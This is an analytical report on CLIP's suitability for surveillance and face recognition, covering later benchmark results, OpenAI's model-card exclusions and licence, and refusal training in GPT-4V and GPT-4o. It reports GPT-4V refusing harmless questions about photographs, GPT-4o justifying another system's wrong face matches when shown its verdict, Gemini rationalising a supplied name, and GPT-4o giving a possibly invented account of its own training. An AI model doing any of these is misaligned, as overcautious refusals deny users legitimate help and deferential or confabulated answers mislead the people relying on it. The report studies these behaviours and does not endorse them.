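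They also broke down the results by demographic group. Radford and colleagues could not do this with CelebA, and they warn in a footnote that it over-represents lighter skin tones. Qwen2-VL-7B was right for 76.7% of pairs in the group labelled Caucasian, 68.4% for Indian, 65.6% for Asian and 60.4% for African. The specialist model scored between 97.7% and 99.3% for all four. CLIP may have had similar gaps, which a single accuracy figure for CelebA would not show.

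Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested no commercial models. In a small experiment, Sony and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 pairs of LFW photographs, half of which AdaFace had got wrong. When asked neutrally whether both photographs showed the same person, GPT-4o was right every time. When the prompt included AdaFace's verdict and asked for an explanation, it was right for only 116 pairs, because it often justified AdaFace's mistakes. The perfect score may be partly due to the people's fame, since LFW consists of web photographs and GPT-4o may have recognized some of them.

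Models seem to match faces better when they know the person's name. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models match a face to one of four others. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 83.9% of the time for celebrities it could name and 65.7% for invented people. The gap may be partly visual, because the model's internal representations also separated the celebrities better than the invented people.

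Shahgir and colleagues tested whom each model could name, using AI-generated variations on photographs of 14 East Asian male celebrities. The 2-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL named 10, 11 and 10 of them at least once in four images. Gemma 3 named 10 with 4 billion parameters and 8 with 12 billion. InternVL3.5-14B did much worse on a broader set of 21 people. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump every time, Cristiano Ronaldo once, and none of the others.

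Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, also found no consistent improvement with size on 340 yes-or-no questions about celebrities. The 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL3.5 beat the 14-billion one by 7.4 points. Qwen3-VL's 8-billion version beat the 32-billion one by 1.8 points, or only six questions. Parameter count is only one measure of a model's ability, and the best commercial systems of late 2026 may well do better than any of these open models. Still, these results offer little support for the idea that size alone makes models better at naming faces.

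Giving a chatbot a candidate name can also change its answer. In *Contrastive Privacy* (2026), researchers obscured a photograph that included Leonardo DiCaprio and asked Gemini 3 Pro to identify the people in it. Gemini named two other public figures, and its guesses changed when the researchers repeated the question. But when it was given DiCaprio's name, it could give reasons to think he was in the picture.

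## The authors' judgment, the model card and what followed

Radford and colleagues judged from their tests that CLIP had little to offer for ordinary surveillance in 2021, but that it and similar models could make unusual kinds of surveillance possible and let less skilled people build such systems. In the model card, OpenAI ruled out surveillance uses however well CLIP performs. This rule is compatible with the researchers' judgment, which was a prediction about what people would want to do with CLIP, not about what they should do.

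### Why common surveillance tasks had better tools

Radford and colleagues argue that CLIP's advantage is greatest where few labelled examples exist, because it doesn't need them. But face recognition is in such demand that developers had already collected large sets of labelled faces and trained specialist systems on them, so anyone who can get one of those systems gains little from CLIP. The researchers write that CLIP's results are not competitive with those of Google's Celebrity Recognition service.

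The CLIP paper doesn't give the Google service's accuracy on the CelebA photographs, so the size of the gap between the service and CLIP is unclear. Later measurements still support the authors' judgment. AdaFace in Sony and colleagues' test, and even the free Python package in Bhat and Jain's, matched faces better than CLIP. CLIP's one advantage was that it could work from a name, whereas a specialist system needs a reference photograph. The advantage is small because, if CLIP learned someone's name and face from the web, other people can probably find a photograph of them there too.

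OpenAI did not design CLIP for object detection, which means drawing a box around each object in an image and naming it, or for semantic segmentation, which means assigning every pixel to a category. CLIP gives only one score for how well a whole caption matches a whole image. Radford and colleagues point out that people who want detection or segmentation can use Detectron2, a free software library that Facebook's AI researchers released in 2019. CLIP's near-random result on small features in the CCTV images is consistent with it being less suited to these tasks than Detectron2, but Radford and colleagues didn't run Detectron2 on the same frames.

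This step is weaker than the first, because a detector and CLIP can work together. The detector can find each person and vehicle in a frame, cut it out and pass the enlarged crop to CLIP, which can compare it with any caption. Even with cropping, CLIP could hardly tell opposite actions apart in Rabasseda and colleagues' clips. But Saha and colleagues' accident detector made good use of a similar combination, with a newer model in place of CLIP.

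### The niche-use prediction

Ordinary detectors recognise the categories in their training data, such as people and cars. Probably nobody has a labelled collection of images of people carrying ladders after dark, and few customers would pay for one. With CLIP, someone can type a description of that scene and see whether the model recognises it. Radford and colleagues therefore predict that such models could enable surveillance uses for which no suitable model or dataset exists, and could reduce the skill needed to build such applications.

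The claim about skill is easy to check. OpenAI's CLIP repository has an example program that sorts an image into one of 100 categories in 20 lines of code, excluding comments. The Hugging Face page for ViT-L/14 has a three-statement version that takes an image and a list of labels. A user could replace the labels "animals, humans, landscape" with more sinister ones in a few seconds, without knowing any machine learning.

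There is much less evidence that the result would work. Neither of the paper's tests covered a niche use, since labelled data already existed for outdoor scenes and celebrities' faces. The fine-grained CCTV task came closest, and CLIP did badly at it. The prediction follows from how CLIP works, and the test results add little support for it. The authors rate CLIP's performance on these tasks as non-trivial but not exceptional.

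CLIP also lets people build a classifier without collecting training data, but they still need labelled examples of an event to measure how often the classifier misses it. If the event appears in one frame in 10,000, they would have to go through about a million random frames to find 100 examples.

An inaccurate model can still be useful if a person checks its output, as in a search of stored footage. CLIP ranked captions for one image in the paper's tests, but in a search it ranks images for one caption, so nobody has to supply a list of candidate captions that might be wrong. In an invented example, an archive holds 100,000 images and an investigator wants the 50 that show a certain kind of event. If CLIP flags 60% of those and 2% of the rest, it returns 30 correct images and about 2,000 wrong ones. That many wrong images would make it hopeless as an alarm, but the investigator will find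 30 of the 50 by looking through about 2,000 images instead of 100,000.

The errors in the stress test matter less in a search. A search for a white car might also return red ones, but a person can quickly discard those. Top-1 accuracy doesn't measure how well CLIP ranks images. Rabasseda and colleagues' test comes closer, because CLIP had to rank surveillance clips, and it did far better than a random order. The queries were other clips, though, and typed descriptions might do better or worse. The prediction is therefore more plausible for search than for automatic alarms. Much stored footage goes unwatched because watching it takes so long. This protects people's privacy, and a search tool weakens that protection even if it misses two images in five.

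### Two reasons to rule out a use

In a footnote, Radford and colleagues say that a model can be unfit for a use either because it performs too poorly or because AI is inappropriate for that use. Their argument that CLIP has low appeal for surveillance is almost entirely about performance, so it weakens as models improve.

In the model card, OpenAI puts every deployed use of CLIP, commercial or not, out of scope for the time being because accuracy varies so much with the choice of categories. It also advises against undeployed uses, such as image search in a constrained environment, unless someone has tested the model thoroughly in that setting with a fixed set of categories. A user who meets this condition gives up the freedom to invent categories on the spot, which was CLIP's main attraction.

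In CLIP's model card, OpenAI declares certain uses in surveillance and facial recognition "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model".

The model card also reports that CLIP averaged about 93% accuracy at assigning the race labels in FairFace and about 63% at assigning age groups. A camera that sorted passers-by by race might therefore work rather well, but greater accuracy would make it more useful for discrimination. Performance alone therefore can't settle whether such a use is acceptable. OpenAI adds that it ran these tests to reveal possible risks and does not endorse such tasks.

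OpenAI's stated reason for the exclusion doesn't quite match either half of the footnote. OpenAI writes that using AI for such tasks "can be premature currently", because there are too few testing norms and checks to ensure fair use. That reason would lapse once good norms existed, yet the exclusion is meant to apply "always". Someone who thinks mass face recognition is wrong even with excellent testing would want a different reason.

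The rule is also vague because it covers "certain use cases" in surveillance and facial recognition without listing them. It is hard to tell, for example, whether it extends to counting free spaces in a car park. This matters little while every deployed use is out of scope, but it would matter if OpenAI lifted that general restriction and kept the narrower one.

### What the exclusion could enforce

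OpenAI published the CLIP repository under the MIT License, as Cubert's *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026) records. The licence lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the software, provided they keep the copyright notice and licence text. It does not ban surveillance. The model card's exclusions express OpenAI's intentions, and a company would not break the licence by ignoring them.

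The repository holds the code, which downloads the weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) from a separate server when a user first requests a model, so it is debatable whether the licence covers them. Cubert, a company that published its own copy of one set of weights in September 2026, includes the licence text with it.

OpenAI released the weights in stages. Two models that were not in the celebrity test came out with the announcement in January 2021, and the four that were in it followed over the next year:

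| Model | Weights released | Accuracy with 100 names |
|---|---|---|
| RN50x4 | March 2021 | 52.8% |
| RN50x16 | July 2021 | 52.7% |
| RN50x64 | January 2022 | 56.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | January 2022 | 59.2% |

For about a year, people could read how well the best model identified celebrities but could not run the model. If the delay was a precaution, it offered only limited protection against this risk, because a model that scored only 6.4 points lower was available by March 2021.

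After release, OpenAI had no practical way to stop a use it disliked. The model runs on the user's own computer, even without a graphics processor, and OpenAI doesn't see the images or captions. It also couldn't recall the copies. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, counted 3,580 forks (users' own copies of the repository) in May 2025.

Other groups also trained equivalents from scratch. LAION, the organisation behind the public image collections mentioned earlier, trained a CLIP model on about two billion image-text pairs. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16* repeats OpenAI's statement that the model is a "research output for research communities". LAION had no obligation to copy this wording, so OpenAI had some influence on another developer. A cautious company's lawyers might also notice such a warning before approving a product. But such warnings mainly influence people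 who already care what the developer thinks, and those people are probably not the greatest concern.

### Which results reached readers

The shorter accounts of CLIP include the celebrity results but omit the CCTV ones. In its announcement, OpenAI gave the celebrity figures for 100 and 1,000 names and noted that widely available commercial models did better. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the celebrity figures in their August 2021 paper.

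This gives a slightly odd picture of the risk. OpenAI's announcement introduces the celebrity test as a way to explore the concern that CLIP makes niche tasks easier. But face recognition is the paper's leading example of a common task with strong existing systems, where CLIP adds the least. The CCTV test was a better guide to niche uses, since the authors wrote their own captions for it. The short versions also omit the near-random result on small features, which is the paper's best reason to doubt that CLIP would work well for automated monitoring.

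Agarwal and colleagues wrote about more than surveillance. They presented niche tasks and the effect of class design on bias as the two main challenges. They also argued that developers should judge a model by where people will use it and whom it will affect, as well as by its accuracy.

Press coverage focused on bias. VentureBeat's *Audit finds gender and age bias in OpenAI's CLIP model* described the work as an OpenAI audit conducted with Jack Clark, by then the company's former policy director. Five of the six authors had also written the CLIP paper, so this was not the outside inspection that "audit" may suggest. Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model* said the findings raised the possibility that CLIP was not appropriate for facial recognition. That makes bias the reason not to use CLIP for this purpose, but OpenAI's rule would exclude an unbiased CLIP too.

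### The call for further study

Radford and colleagues end their discussion by asking other researchers to help work out what models like CLIP can and can't do. They list five aims:

- finding beneficial uses early
- drawing attention to sensitive tasks that may need policymakers to step in
- describing biases more fully
- building suites of tests
- identifying ways in which the models fail

Researchers have since done much of this work, though not necessarily in response to the paper. Kang and colleagues explained why CLIP confuses attributes, and Chew and colleagues measured its tendency to miss objects away from the centre of an image. VESSI and SOVABench are much closer to proper surveillance test suites than the original 515 frames were. The authors had hoped for tests early in a model's development, but these two arrived in 2026, five years after the paper and four after OpenAI released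 its strongest CLIP models.

The original CCTV test was a poor start for such a suite, because nobody else can run it on a newer model and compare the scores without the full captions and the list of video sequences. Other researchers can at least reuse the CelebA photographs.

Policymakers were harder to reach. The surveillance discussion took up two pages near the end of a long technical paper, where a legislator would be unlikely to look, and the shorter documents left out half of the surveillance evidence. OpenAI later worked on the subject mostly within its own products, where it could set the rules itself.

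### From measuring identification to measuring refusal

In September 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4V, a version of its GPT-4 language model that accepts images. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the safety tests that preceded the release, which again used CelebA. The researchers had tested how often CLIP could name a person, and for GPT-4V they also tested how often the model would decline to do so.

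The photographs of public figures came from CelebA, a second celebrity collection and pictures of members of the US Congress. OpenAI used pictures of employees to represent private and semi-private individuals, whom the CLIP test had left out. After training, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

That 0% largely repeats the finding that GPT-4V declined to answer, and doesn't show that it was unable to recognise faces. OpenAI's accuracy tests offered five possible answers, so a model that guessed at random would score about 20%. A score of zero makes sense only if refusals count as wrong answers. A model that refused 98% of the time and guessed otherwise would then score 0.4%. In an appendix, OpenAI separately plots how well the model could tell people apart and name prominent celebrities and politicians.

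CLIP could not have passed such a test, because it returns a score for every caption. Anyone can also run it without OpenAI's involvement. GPT-4V produces text, so OpenAI could train it to decline requests, and people reached it through OpenAI's service, where the company could monitor requests and act against abuse. Because OpenAI controlled access to GPT-4V, it could largely enforce a rule that had been only advice for CLIP.

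The rule also required GPT-4V to refuse to say whether two photographs showed the same person, to state someone's age or race, or to guess at things an image can't show, such as a person's job. It did not cover location. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could work out where a photograph was taken and found that the model could usually identify nothing more precise than the city, which would still interest someone trying to trace a person.

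Refusals disadvantage people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI had tested GPT-4V with Be My Eyes, a service that describes photographs for blind and partially sighted people. By September 2023, the trial had 16,000 users, who requested about 25,000 descriptions a day. Many wanted to know what the people around them looked like, as sighted people can. OpenAI said it was designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone, and it hoped to find a safe way to allow naming some day. It left open whether a model should identify even a public figure such as Alan Turing.

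The early refusals were also clumsy. In *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (2023), outside researchers gave the model 20 questions from GQA, a benchmark about the contents of photographs. It refused four, though 20 questions are too few to give a reliable refusal rate. The model would not say which side of a photograph "the male person" was on, but it did say whether "the male person" seemed to be sitting. Neither question asks for anyone's identity, and it is hard to see why the model should refuse only one of them. OpenAI called its refusals "fairly broad but imperfect".

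OpenAI extended the approach to sound with its next major model, GPT-4o. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the company trained the model to refuse to infer traits such as a speaker's race, religious beliefs or criminal history from their voice, and to hedge its answers about some other traits. The model responded correctly to such requests more often than an early version did, by 24 percentage points.

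It is less clear how firmly GPT-4o applied the older rule about faces. In one example in *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark for personalised models, GPT-4o was given a reference photograph of a person and asked whether that person was in another image. It answered "Unknown". When asked why, it cited safety training and European law. That explanation is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can write a plausible account of its training without access to the facts. By contrast, Sony and colleagues got GPT-4o to compare every pair of faces in their experiment, a task GPT-4V was meant to refuse. OpenAI may have relaxed the rule between the two models, or GPT-4o may have followed it only for some wordings.
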